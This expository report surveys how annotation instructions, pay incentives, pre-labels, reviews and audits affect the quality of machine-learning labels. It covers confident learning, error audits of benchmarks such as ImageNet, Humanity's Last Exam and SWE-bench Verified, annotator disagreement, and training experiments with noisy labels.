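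Showing an annotator a bandage and explaining that it doesn't count as an instrument takes little work compared with checking thousands of outlines, but it is hard to know which examples to show. *In Search of Ambiguity* describes a procedure in which workers look for ambiguous cases and the requester then decides whether each belongs to the category. Software adds the decided cases to the instructions, listing those that belong before those that don't, so the requester doesn't have to write any new text. The researchers tried the procedure on six tasks about whether a picture shows something related to dogs, a subject that borderline cases make harder than it sounds.

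### The ramp without a handrail

An experiment on building entrances shows how much annotators' accuracy rate can depend on knowing the client's rule. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) asked 307 people from Prolific to say whether a wheelchair user could get through each of 100 entrances. Each participant received one of three instructions at random.

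One group was told only that an entrance must be accessible to wheelchair users without another person's help. Another got precise rules: no steps, doorsteps of at most two centimetres, and a handrail on every ramp. A third group got the same rules without the height limit or the handrail requirement. Average accuracy was 74.9 percent with the general principle, 76.8 percent with the incomplete rules and 85.6 percent with the full rules.

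A gain of 10.7 points is large for a few lines of text, but one of the researchers had made the answer key by applying the full rules. A participant who judged that a wheelchair user could manage a gentle ramp without a handrail would have been marked wrong, even though that judgment may have been correct. Laux and colleagues reply that people with the full rules still made errors, that the rules come from German building codes, and that accessibility should have one shared standard. These are good reasons for a client to choose the rules, but they don't show that the other participants were careless or that the whole gain came from better judgments of which entrances are accessible.

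The difference was greatest for entrances that the key classed as inaccessible. Participants given the general principle got 60 percent of these right, while those given the full rules got 76 percent right. A program trained on the first group's labels would learn to miss many obstacles, or at least many building-code violations.

Half of the participants could also earn a £3 bonus, on top of £4.50 base pay, if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct. The bonus raised accuracy by about two percentage points, about a fifth as much as clear rules did. Its effect was statistically significant only among people with the full rules.

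A vague guideline also costs the annotator money under such a scheme. Someone who is right 85.6 percent of the time has an 84 percent chance of getting at least eight out of ten, compared with 52 percent for someone who is right 74.9 percent of the time. Two equally careful people could have very different chances of a bonus because the requester told only one of them about the handrail.

### Bonuses, thresholds and pay cuts

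In 2009, Mason and Watts offered Mechanical Turk workers different fixed rates per task and let them do as many tasks as they liked (described in Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013, *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*). Better-paid workers did more tasks but didn't do them better, which gave requesters an excuse to pay little. The result is unsurprising, since a fixed rate per task rewards workers for moving on to the next one. Better-paid workers also thought the task was worth more, so they may have felt no better paid than the others.

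Yin and colleagues then offered workers a bonus of between 4 and 32 cents for a perfect result on each of two short tasks, such as finding five differences between two pictures. The size of the bonus had no detectable effect when it was the same for both tasks, but changing it between tasks did. Workers whose bonus fell from 32 cents to 4 found fewer of the five differences in the second task, and their drop was 0.62 differences larger than that of workers offered 4 cents both times.

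People seem to judge pay against what they were paid before. If this also holds for longer work, a platform that cuts rates halfway through a project may get worse labels than if it had paid the low rate from the start. Contractors told Dzieza that several platforms made such cuts. The experiment lasted minutes and paid cents, so applying its result to someone whose rate falls from $21 an hour to $16 is only a plausible guess.

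In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) explained why some bonuses work and others don't. They planted 20 spelling mistakes in an article and paid 1,000 workers 50 cents each to find them. Some could earn another dollar by finding 75 percent of the mistakes that other workers found. Workers offered this bonus found an average of 1.3 more mistakes than those offered no bonus. Paying the extra dollar unconditionally worked equally well but cost $1.50 per person instead of $0.97.

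The researchers also varied the threshold for the bonus. A bonus for finding 75 percent of the mistakes raised the number found by 1.2, and a bonus for finding 25 percent raised it by 1.1, though the second result was only marginally significant. A bonus for finding 100 percent brought no significant gain over no bonus, perhaps because some workers thought the target was out of reach and gave up. The experiment suggests that requesters gain little by asking for a perfect score, but it doesn't prove that 100 percent is a worse target than 75 percent, because the results for the two didn't differ significantly.

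The threat of rejection evidently makes workers try somewhat harder, because they fear losing their pay. Among workers without a bonus, those whom Ho and colleagues promised to pay if they found at least one mistake found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without that promise. This result is the best evidence for platforms' harsh rules, but the task took only about nine minutes, so it doesn't show how the fear affects people over months.

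Neither money nor fear improves accuracy when people are already doing what they can. Ho and colleagues asked 400 workers to transcribe short recordings of speakers with heavy accents, and offered some of them a bonus for getting 80, 85 or 90 percent of the words right. Accuracy was about 75 percent without a bonus, and none of the three thresholds changed it significantly. Workers who spent longer on the recordings didn't do better.

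Ho and colleagues recommend that requesters first run a small trial at a fixed rate, to see whether people who take longer produce better work. If they don't, a penalty for errors will mostly take money from people who couldn't have avoided the errors. The disabled annotators who judged whether a wake phrase was clear were probably in this position for the most doubtful clips.

*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (2011) reports an experiment in which workers were most accurate when their pay depended on predicting what other workers would answer. Paying this way suits questions with a correct answer, on which careful people tend to agree, but in comparisons of chatbot replies it would reward people for hiding their own preferences.

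### Test items that show the answer

Test items normally stay hidden, but *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* tested a version that reveals the answer. Mechanical Turk workers drew boxes around every face in 140 photographs, each containing one to fourteen faces. After submitting a test photograph, they saw the correct boxes next to their own, the faces they had missed, and a score for each box.

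The researchers, most of them at Amazon, measured quality by intersection over union, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. This measure is stricter than the related Dice score. In the earlier example, with areas of 120 and 100 pixels and 90 in common, intersection over union is 90 / 130, or 69 percent, while Dice is 82 percent. A missed face counts as zero.

Ordinary work scored 73.7 percent on average, and quality fell as the number of faces rose. Most of the remedies the researchers tried made quality worse. Paying in proportion to the number of faces lowered the score to 69.1 percent. A small base payment with a bonus for each correct box lowered it to 59.5 percent, perhaps because workers didn't trust a stranger to pay the bonus. Splitting a photograph into portions of up to three faces didn't help.

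Visible test items raised the score to 75.5 percent. An improved version reached 79.3 percent. It showed workers their running score, combined bonuses with the threat of exclusion, and immediately gave anyone who failed a test photograph another one. The improvement was greatest on crowded photographs. Workers also needed less time per photograph than those without feedback, 168 seconds instead of 183.

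It is unclear how much of this was learning, because the improved version changed several things at once and many workers left after a few photographs when they saw that somebody was checking. If the weaker ones left, the average would rise even if nobody learned anything. But workers who got all their test photographs at the start did worse over time, while those who got them regularly kept up their quality, which suggests that continued feedback has some effect.

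Whether the requester promised a bonus or threatened exclusion made no significant difference. If that holds elsewhere, a company can choose the kinder method, offering bonuses, without getting worse labels, though it has to pay the bonuses. Showing annotators the answers also lets them spot mistakes in the answer key, but the requester then needs a steady supply of new test photographs because workers will soon recognise the old ones.

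### Working time

Annotators in India and contractors in the United States said that short time limits made them careless or forced them to work unpaid. The experiments on pay and instructions are consistent with this but do not directly test it. In the proofreading task, each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more mistakes found. Participants who labelled entrances using the full rules took 15 percent longer per image than those using the general principle. Slower participants were more accurate among those using the full rules, but not among those using the general principle.

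In both cases people chose their own pace, so those who took longer may have been more conscientious and might have done well under a tight deadline too. More time also doesn't always help. When the Amazon researchers split up the photographs of faces, the total working time per photograph more than tripled, but the boxes got no better.

To measure the effect of a deadline, a company would have to assign it at random. The Indian company that raised its target from 30 images a day to 65 could have given each target to a different group of annotators and had someone relabel a sample from each group without knowing its target. Within weeks, it would have learned how many errors the faster pace caused. It could also have found that annotators can label 50 images a day without losing accuracy but start missing pedestrians at 65, which a manager needs to know when a client asks for more.

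### Starting from a proposed label

An annotator with a pre-label is in much the same position as a reviewer, since both decide whether to change a label that a person or a machine has proposed. The surgical images give an idea of how often people leave a bad label in place. With the picture guideline, experienced reviewers who were looking for mistakes reduced severe errors from about 12 percent to 10.5 percent, so roughly six out of seven remained, including any that the reviewers added.

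One remedy in the face experiment gave workers a photograph with the boxes that earlier workers had drawn. They could add up to three more, adjust the existing ones or declare the photograph finished. The score fell from 73.7 to 55.6 percent, the worst result of all. The researchers suspect that some workers mistook the task for an ordinary checking job and declared photographs finished too early. Pre-labels carry a similar risk when the model has missed a pedestrian, because annotators have no box to correct.

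Other experiments have been more encouraging. According to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing*, Papadopoulos and colleagues had people accept or reject boxes that a program proposed, and got results comparable to drawing boxes by hand. Adhikari and Huttunen trained a program on a first portion of the images and had people add or remove boxes on the rest, which cut the manual work by up to 75 percent. Both experiments used collections with about two or three objects per image, which an annotator can check more quickly than the 14 faces in a crowd.

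Even an annotator who accepts many of a model's wrong proposals may produce better labels with them than without. If the model gets 95 percent of boxes right, and the annotator leaves those alone but accepts 40 percent of the wrong ones, 2 percent of the finished boxes are wrong. If the same person gets 4 percent wrong when drawing from scratch, the proposals halve the error rate. But if the model gets only 85 percent of wheelchair users right, 6 percent of those boxes end up wrong and the annotator would have done better alone, which the overall accuracy rate would not show.

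Language models can also replace human reviewers, but the effect on label quality depends heavily on whether they change labels or only flag them. Suppose 300 of 10,000 labels are wrong, and a model flags 80 percent of the wrong labels and 5 percent of the correct ones. It flags 240 wrong labels and 485 correct ones. If the company lets the model overwrite every label it flags, and the model corrects all 240 errors, it still replaces 485 correct labels with wrong ones. Together with the 60 errors it missed, that leaves 545 wrong labels, up from 300.

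If a person checks only the 725 flagged labels instead, corrects 70 percent of the errors among them and wrongly changes 1 percent of the correct ones, about 137 errors remain. If the same person checked all 10,000 labels, 187 would remain, because they would wrongly change many more correct labels. On these assumptions, using an imperfect model to flag labels reduces the reading by more than nine-tenths and leaves fewer errors.

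The advantage depends on the person's treating a flag as a question. Somebody who expects flagged labels to be wrong may change correct ones more readily. If they spoil 10 percent of the wrongly flagged labels, about 180 errors remain, and nearly all of the gain in accuracy is gone. The model's 80 percent may also be optimistic when a similar model made the pre-labels, since the two are likely to overlook the same things. (Audits of finished datasets also use models to pick out suspicious labels for people to examine.)

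A company can measure both effects by planting known errors in a batch and showing the model's flags to half of its reviewers, chosen at random. It should count both the errors each group finds and the correct labels each group changes.

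## Audits and re-labelling of finished datasets

A company can plant known errors in a batch to see which ones its reviewers miss. Once a dataset is public, outsiders can look for the errors that remain. They recheck some or all of the labels, count the wrong ones and sometimes publish a corrected version.

Most of these audits cover test sets, because they are usually much smaller than training sets and a wrong test label directly distorts a model's score. Companies also rarely publish their training data. If a dataset's makers split one labelled collection at random, the error rate in the test set is a fair estimate of the rate in the training set. If they checked the test labels more carefully, which is a sensible use of a limited budget, the training labels probably have a higher error rate.

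### How a program picks out suspect labels

Checking 50,000 images by hand is slow, so auditors often use a program to pick out the labels most likely to be wrong. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a popular method that needs only the existing labels and a model's predictions. The model must not have trained on the labels it is used to check, or it might repeat them. Auditors therefore divide the data into, say, four parts, train a model on three, predict the labels of the fourth, and rotate until every item has a prediction.

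Suppose annotators have labelled eight street images as showing either a pedestrian or a cyclist, and the model gives these probabilities.

| Image | Given label | Pedestrian | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pedestrian | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 2 | pedestrian | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 3 | pedestrian | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 4 | pedestrian | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 5 | cyclist | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 6 | cyclist | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 7 | cyclist | 0.48 | 0.52 |
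| 8 | cyclist | 0.62 | 0.38 |

The program first calculates a threshold for each category by averaging the model's predicted probability of that category over the images labelled with it. The threshold is 0.70 for "pedestrian" and 0.60 for "cyclist", each averaged over four images.

It then assigns an image to a category only if the probability reaches that category's threshold. (If an image reaches both, the higher probability wins.)

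| | Probably a pedestrian | Probably a cyclist | Reaches no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Labelled pedestrian** | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Labelled cyclist** | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Only image 4 has a suspect label. To estimate the overall error rate, the program scales each row up to the number of labels in it, which here gives one error in eight. In a large dataset, it would also rank the suspect labels, starting with those where the model scores another label furthest above the current one.

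The model also gives "pedestrian" the highest probability for image 8, but 0.62 is below its usual confidence for pedestrians, so the program does not flag the label. Without the thresholds, a model that is overconfident about one category would cause the program to flag far too many images as belonging to it. The drawback is that image 8 may really show somebody pushing a bicycle, and nobody will check it again.

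Confident learning assumes that mistakes depend on the true category and not on the particular image. This is only partly true, since people mislabel blurred images more often than sharp ones. A bigger weakness is that the model can learn the annotators' mistakes. If they labelled everyone on a motorbike as a pedestrian, the model will confidently do the same, and the program won't flag those labels. The method is therefore better at finding isolated slips than shared misunderstandings, which extra reviewers also tend to miss.

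People still have to check labels flagged as possible errors. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that in experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the labels that confident learning flagged did not match the errors that people recognised.

### Ten well-known datasets

The best-known audit of this kind is *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), which applied confident learning to find suspected label errors in ten datasets that researchers had long used to compare models. Mechanical Turk workers then checked every suspected error in eight of the datasets and a random sample in the two largest. Five workers saw each item and chose between the given label, the one confident learning suggested, both and neither. If fewer than three chose the given label, the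 researchers counted it as an error. On average, the workers confirmed about half of the suspected errors.

| Dataset | Content | Items | Suspects | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 10,000 | 100 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | photographs, 10 categories | 10,000 | 275 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | photographs, 100 categories | 10,000 | 2,235 | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256* | photographs | 29,780 | 2,360 | 1.54% |
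| ImageNet | photographs, 1,000 categories | 50,000 | 5,440 | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw* | sketches | 50,426,266 | 6,825,383 | 10.12% |
| 20news | newsgroup posts | 7,532 | 93 | 1.09% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 25,000 | 1,310 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews* | product reviews | 9,996,437 | 533,249 | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 20,371 | 307 | 1.35% |

The three datasets with an asterisk have no separate test set, so the researchers audited each one in full. The other rates apply only to test data or, for ImageNet, the validation images that researchers use as a test set.

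The average label error rate is 3.3 percent. On these figures, only MNIST and CIFAR-10 would meet a 99 percent accuracy target, and CIFAR-100, ImageNet and QuickDraw would miss even a 95 percent target. The true error rates are higher, because the workers checked only the labels flagged as possible errors.

Some of these errors are unrelated to the quality control of annotation, because no annotator assigned the labels. The labels in IMDB and Amazon Reviews come from reviewers' ratings, and those in QuickDraw come from a game that told players what to draw. If a customer gives a product five stars but complains about it at length, the review gets the wrong label.

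Many of the "errors" are also open to dispute. A majority of workers preferred the program's suggestion for 1,428 of the 2,916 ImageNet labels that failed the check. A majority thought that both labels fitted in 597 cases and that neither did in 293, and there was no majority in the other 598. Workers also reached no majority on 552 of the 725 supposed errors in film reviews, and a review that praises the acting but criticises the plot may not have a correct label.

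Experts reviewed 1,934 ImageNet images, about half of which the program had flagged, to find out what it had missed. They spent 67 seconds on each label, compared with the workers' five, and discussed every image on which they disagreed. They found errors in 41 percent of the flagged images and 16 percent of the others. Since the program had flagged only 11 percent of ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues estimate that closer to 20 percent of the dataset's labels are wrong, more than three times the rate in the table.

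More than half of the newly found errors were images to which both labels applied, such as a photograph of a desk with a keyboard on it. ImageNet's error rate is about 3 percent if only labels with an agreed replacement count as errors, and about 6 percent if every suspect label that the workers rejected counts. The experts' figures imply a rate of about 20 percent, or about 9 percent if images to which both labels applied are excluded. A client who writes "99 percent" into a contract also has to choose what counts as an error.

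### What the corrections did to the rankings

Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 models on ImageNet and found that correcting the labels left the overall ranking largely the same. This suggests that people can still use uncorrected labels to tell which of two models is better, at least if few of the labels are wrong.

The ranking of 34 models changed when Northcutt and colleagues looked only at images with a wrong label and an agreed correction. NASNet, a large model, came first on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones. The small model ResNet-18 went from last to first. The researchers suggest that large models had learned to reproduce the annotators' systematic mistakes. They calculate that ResNet-18 would beat the larger ResNet-50 if these mislabelled images made up about 9 percent of the test set instead of 2.9 percent.

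How they found the errors may explain part of the reversal. They used a ResNet-50 to flag the images and kept those for which workers agreed with its suggestion, so models that resemble ResNet-50 were likely to do well on them. This would help explain NASNet's fall, but not why ResNet-18 finished ahead of ResNet-50. A small model also overtook a larger one from the same family on CIFAR-10. The warning about noisy test sets therefore seems sound, though NASNet's drop from first to 29th probably overstates the problem.

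### Humanity's Last Exam

Current benchmarks are much harder to audit than sets of labelled photographs, because few people can answer the questions. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains 2,500 questions on more than 100 subjects. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote them and competed for a prize pool of $500,000, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI organised the project and presented it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Nature, 2026).

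The organisers tested the submitted questions on leading models and kept those the models got wrong. Like Outlier's rule against easy questions, this filter removes many sound questions but hardly any with a wrong official answer. To find mistakes, the organisers ran a "bug bounty", which rewarded people for reporting errors, until March 2025. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* states that they removed every error that participants had correctly flagged.

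*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and the reference solution, and several models each attempted the question eight times. In-house experts weighed the results and accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams of experts then proposed repairs to the faulty ones, and the in-house experts settled on corrected versions of 1,143. The remaining 689 are uncertain, for instance because specialists disagreed or nobody on the project knew enough to decide.

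This doesn't mean 73 percent of the official answers were wrong. Some questions left out a necessary assumption, and others had a formatting mistake that changed the meaning. The researchers also classed questions from fields without a firm standard of proof as uncertain, and many of those questions may be good.

Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. If the whole gain came from those questions, they made up roughly 18 percent (7/40) to 33 percent (10/30) of the total. An expert who answered every question correctly would have lost a large share of the marks on the original version.

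The corrections carry some risk of circularity, because models helped to identify the faulty answers and then scored higher. If an expert accepted a model's confident answer to a question that neither could settle, the change would raise the score without improving the test. Zhai and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, which develops AI models, left the final decision to people. But the fieldwork in China showed that annotators sometimes follow a model against their own judgement, and experts may do so too.

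HLE's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reported in "Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5" (October 2026) that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 percent on it in independent testing. The firm now treats the original HLE as a legacy test in its *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

Such a test needs a more accurate answer key as models improve. Suppose 5 percent of the questions still have a wrong answer in the key, and a model loses a mark on all of them. Those questions account for about a sixth of the lost marks for a model that scores 68 percent, but half for one that scores 90 percent, so much of the better model's apparent weakness comes from errors in the key.

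### Tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, uses automatic tests instead of conventional labels. A model has to repair a fault in real software, and its solution counts as correct if the software then passes the tests. The benchmark is called "Verified" because software developers screened the problems by hand. Yet according to Epoch AI's "SWE-bench Verified" (September 2026), OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, because many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions and because models had seen some of the problems in training.

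A test can reject a correct solution if it demands a detail that the task never mentioned, such as a particular name for a new function. The client who rejected the dry-grass labels did much the same. The developers who screened the problems could read each task and its tests, but anticipating every legitimate solution is hard. Strong models now produce so many different solutions that they reveal flaws in tests that once looked fair.

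Language models can also help find errors in the answer keys of ordinary exams. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how well these models reason about statistics, rechecked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong answers in the key of a high-school exam with 25 such questions, and none in two other exams. This check takes little work, but it misses an error in the key when most of the models give the same wrong answer.

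Other audits check less than a reader might assume. *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models cope with misleading information, reports that people examined 150 of its 959 items and found a problem in one. They checked whether the texts followed the intended design, and for that the result is excellent. The audit assumed that the underlying facts were correct, so it gives no error rate for the answers. If the 150 items behave like a simple random sample, one fault is compatible with a true rate of design faults of up to about 3.7 percent. The faulty item was left in the published version.

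### How dataset makers report quality

Audits cover only the datasets that someone thought worth auditing. Klie and colleagues' survey of text datasets was much broader. Of the 591 publications they collected, 277 reported no human annotation and 16 used people only to validate automatic labels, which leaves the 298 mentioned earlier.

They rated quality management as excellent in about 25 percent of the publications with human annotators and as sufficient in about 45 percent. The other 30 percent were subpar, meaning that the makers reported no agreement figure, validation, inspection or error rate, and at most combined several people's labels. One author assigned all the ratings, favouring the better grade when in doubt. The distinction between excellent and sufficient is therefore imprecise, but publications that report no checks are easy to recognise.

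Only 18 percent of the publications with human annotators reported an error rate. The median reported rate was 6 percent, above the 5 percent that a 95 percent accuracy target would allow.

Most of these estimates came from small samples. Half of the dataset makers who checked a sample looked at 200 items or fewer, which is too few for a precise estimate. None gave a statistical reason for their sample size. Klie and colleagues recommend checking at least 500 items.

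Dataset makers also misused measures of annotator agreement. About half of the publications that reported one did not interpret it. Others called values below 0.3 "reasonable", applied rules of thumb to measures they were not designed for, or used a formula for two annotators when they had more. About one in nine relied on the plain percentage of agreement, which can be high by chance. Klie and colleagues found no confidence intervals for agreement.

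Their main warning example is TACRED, a collection of sentences in which people marked relations such as who works for whom. Its makers had crowdworkers validate a quarter of the labels, then inspected 300 themselves and estimated that 6.7 percent were wrong. Other researchers later checked the entire dataset, including the training data, and found that 23.9 percent of the labels were wrong.

Sample size can't be the main explanation for this discrepancy, which Klie and colleagues take as a reason for larger samples. A random sample of 300 with 6.7 percent errors points to a true rate between about 4 and 10 percent. If the true rate were 23.9 percent, the dataset's makers should have found around 72 errors, but they found 20. Either their sample was unrepresentative or, more likely, they accepted labels that the later team rejected. Checking 3,000 labels by the same standard would have made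 their estimate more precise but left it about as low.

### Disagreement that more checking doesn't remove

When two careful teams apply different standards, one option is to ask more people. For CIFAR-10H, Peterson and colleagues (2019) collected about 50 labels for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2023) report in *Annotating Ambiguous Images* that for 78 percent of the images, at least 95 percent of the labels agreed.

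Annotators did not reach near-unanimity on the other 22 percent of images, while the 2021 audit found errors in about half a percent of the test set's labels. Some of the gap comes from carelessness, since three stray clicks out of 50 are enough to push an image below 95 percent agreement. But the photographs are also tiny, and in some of them people can't tell a cat from a dog. Specialised images can be harder still, and in a collection of mouse-bone images, annotators came close to unanimity on only 48 percent.

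Language leaves even more room for disagreement. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) studied judgements about whether one sentence follows from another, such as whether a man carrying a guitar is a musician. The disagreements persisted when the researchers collected more ratings and when they varied the amount of context, whereas random slips would have mattered less with more ratings.

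An ordinary project collects too few labels per item to reveal such a split. If 84 percent of careful people prefer one chatbot answer and 16 percent the other, as in the earlier InstructGPT calculation, three annotators will all agree about 60 percent of the time (0.84³ + 0.16³), and the comparison will look settled.

### Five reasons for a bad label

How a manager should respond to disagreement depends on its source. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) identifies five sources of trouble, based on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. The table's examples come from cases described earlier.

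| Source | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error: the annotator didn't follow the instructions | A clearly visible pedestrian has no box | Feedback or retraining |
| Ambiguity: the instructions are incomplete | Nobody told annotators that a ramp needs a handrail | A better guideline |
| Impossibility: the item lacks the necessary information | A listing could be for a film or a video game | Better data, or removing the item |
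| Subjectivity: the label depends on opinions or values | One chatbot answer seems more helpful than another | Clearer instructions or different categories |
| Identity: the wrong person or machine gave the label | A chatbot wrote what should be a human judgement | Removing the annotator |

A reviewer who corrects individual labels mainly helps when disagreement comes from annotator error. Harvey and colleagues note that managers often treat all disagreement as error, and that some have rejected large numbers of annotators and refused to pay them because of it. If the guideline was ambiguous, the replacement annotators will disagree just as much.

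Harvey and colleagues argue that annotation is a form of measurement, so people who design labels should ask both whether they are repeatable and whether they capture the right thing. One interviewee's team had studied gender stereotypes in trial transcripts. The team couldn't agree on whether to count each sentence of an exchange separately, so it labelled whole exchanges instead, expecting this to raise agreement. The labels became more consistent but less informative, because they recorded an insinuation made five times in an exchange the same way as one made once, even though the repetition probably affects a jury more.

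Giving annotators the same items again some weeks later is a simple way to separate slips from real differences. Annotators who slipped will often choose differently the second time, while those with a firm opinion will repeat their choice. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of only 56 publications that measured this consistency, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-processing research.

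### One answer or a distribution

In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) object to the search for a single correct label. They reviewed 346 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and argue that the usual methods wrongly treat differences between people as noise. For example, annotators are more likely to flag hate speech aimed at their own racial group, and women in one study saw dangers in street scenes that men did not. A majority vote among mostly male annotators would label such a street safe, and repeating the vote with the same group would give the same result.

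Munir and colleagues also argue that annotators who fear losing pay give the answer they think the requester wants, which agrees with the fieldwork in China and Argentina. If they are right, high agreement among annotators can be a sign of strict enforcement. But their review can't show how often this happens. They selected papers partly by searching for terms such as "epistemic justice" and "invisible work", so critics of the idea that each item has a single correct answer are probably overrepresented.

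The alternative is to keep the distribution. If seven of ten annotators say that a pedestrian is partly hidden and three say not, the dataset stores 0.7 and 0.3 (a "soft label") instead of "hidden". Schmarje and colleagues compare a model's probabilities with such labels using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of annotators who chose answer i and qᵢ the probability that the model gives it. A perfect match scores zero, and higher is worse. A model that is 99 percent sure the pedestrian is hidden scores 0.78. One that puts the chance at only 30 percent scores 0.34, which is better, although it leans towards the minority's answer. Whether that is the right verdict depends on what the model is for. An honest picture of human opinion should include the doubt, but a developer who needs a yes or no would choose the confident model.

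The main reply to the proposal is that some systems have to act on a single answer. A car has to brake or keep going, a checkout has to charge one price, and a moderator has to remove a post or leave it up. Three of the ten people Harvey and colleagues interviewed believed some of their items were truly ambiguous but said they needed a single label anyway.

The two positions can be reconciled, because a developer can store the distribution of labels and choose an answer later. A carmaker might want its cars to brake if even two of ten annotators see a pedestrian, while a company that counts visitors in a park might use the majority label. If only the majority label were stored, the carmaker couldn't apply its rule. Cost is a harder objection, since most images don't need ten labels. Schmarje and colleagues suggest having a few people label everything and more people label only the items without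 an early consensus. On the 84-to-16 comparison, however, three annotators would all agree more often than not, so the disagreement would usually go unnoticed.

The quality of a label distribution also depends on how carefully the annotators work and who they are. If every annotator makes a careless mistake on 10 percent of images, a clear image will look like a 90-to-10 split of opinion. Fifty labels from people of similar background give a precise picture of that group's views but no information about anyone else's. Keeping distributions makes sense for chatbot preferences, hate speech and doubtful medical images, but for the borders of a clearly visible car it mostly preserves annotators' mistakes.

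### Why the cause of an error stays hidden

A wrong label in a published dataset doesn't show how the error happened. If an auditor finds a cyclist labelled as a pedestrian, the annotator may have hurried, a reviewer may have changed a correct label, three people may have voted for the same mistake, or the client may have changed the definition after the image was finished.

The paper accompanying a dataset often doesn't explain how its labels were made. Klie and colleagues found that 46 percent of publications on labelled data did not explain clearly, or at all, how the makers had settled on a final label. About 40 percent of those with human annotation neither described their categories nor published the guideline or the labelling screen. Flawed categories can also cause errors that are no annotator's fault. ImageNet has two categories for the same swimsuit, the maillot, so anyone who labels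 one has to guess which one the answer key uses.

Comparing error rates across datasets doesn't show whether quality control works either, because some datasets are harder to label. MNIST has far fewer errors than QuickDraw, but its handwritten digits are also much easier to recognise than QuickDraw's hasty sketches. Makers may also check hard datasets more thoroughly, in which case more checking would be associated with more errors even if every check helped. Klie and colleagues recorded which quality-control methods the makers used, but did not measure how those methods affected the labels.

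Rädsch and colleagues could separate the annotators' errors from the reviewers' because they had the outlines from before review. The Chinese annotation standard requires suppliers to keep similar records. An auditor with access to these records could relabel a sample and count how many errors each stage had removed, overlooked or introduced. Suppliers would have to let outsiders see the records, though, and a company that advertises 99 percent accuracy has little to gain from doing so.

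## Training experiments with wrong labels

Researchers measure how much wrong labels harm a model by training the same model on versions of a dataset with different errors, then comparing the results on a test set whose labels they trust. The error rate alone isn't enough to predict the harm. Some models perform almost as well when a fifth of the feedback they train on is wrong, while others fail almost completely because of an error that was rare at first. The harm depends largely on whether the errors are random or follow a pattern that the model can learn.

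### Random flips and consistent mistakes

Suppose annotators say whether a pedestrian is partly hidden, and a program counts "yes" as 1 and "no" as −1. For pedestrians who really are hidden, perfect labels average 1. If annotators give the wrong answer at random 20 percent of the time, the average is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6

The labels still point in the right direction, but the signal has shrunk to 0.6 of its size (in general 1 − 2p, where p is the error rate). Chance variation in an average falls with the square root of the number of examples. For the weaker signal to stand out as clearly, the developer needs about

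1 / 0.6² ≈ 2.8

times as many examples. This is a simple estimate, since a neural network does more than average its labels.

On the same estimate, training takes 1.23 times as many examples when 5 percent of labels are randomly wrong as when all are correct, and 1.04 times as many when 1 percent are wrong. Raising accuracy from 95 to 99 percent therefore helps about as much as having 19 percent more examples. If the labels in NextWealth's hypothetical project were yes-or-no answers with random errors, getting as much information as one perfect label provides would cost $0.23 to $0.31 with the $0.15 labels and $0.36 with the $0.35 labels, not counting repairs and retraining.

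More data doesn't correct a consistent mistake. If every annotator labels people on motorbikes as pedestrians, ten times as many images contain ten times as many of these errors, and the model learns to label riders as pedestrians.

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that, with unlimited data, certain neural networks reach the best possible accuracy as long as the share of wrong labels stays below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of categories. That limit is 50 percent for two categories and 90 percent for ten. The proof requires the errors to be random and spread evenly over the wrong categories, whereas real annotators confuse cats with dogs far more often than with lorries.

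### A hundred random labels for each correct one

An early experiment in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) came close to this limit by adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A random label is right one time in ten, so each digit had on average 11 correct labels and 10 of each wrong one. A small network trained on this mixture still recognised 91 percent of the test digits. A larger network reached 85 percent on the photographs of CIFAR-10 with ten random labels for each correct one.

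These results don't mean that a client can accept such labels, because the researchers added wrong labels and kept all the correct ones, whereas an annotator's mistake replaces a correct label. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct examples does more harm than gaining wrong ones. The network also needed far more data as the noise increased. With ten random labels for each correct one, it took 2,000 correct labels to reach 90 percent accuracy, or 22,000 examples in total. With fifty, it took 10,000 correct labels, or 510,000 examples in total.

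### Errors that people really make

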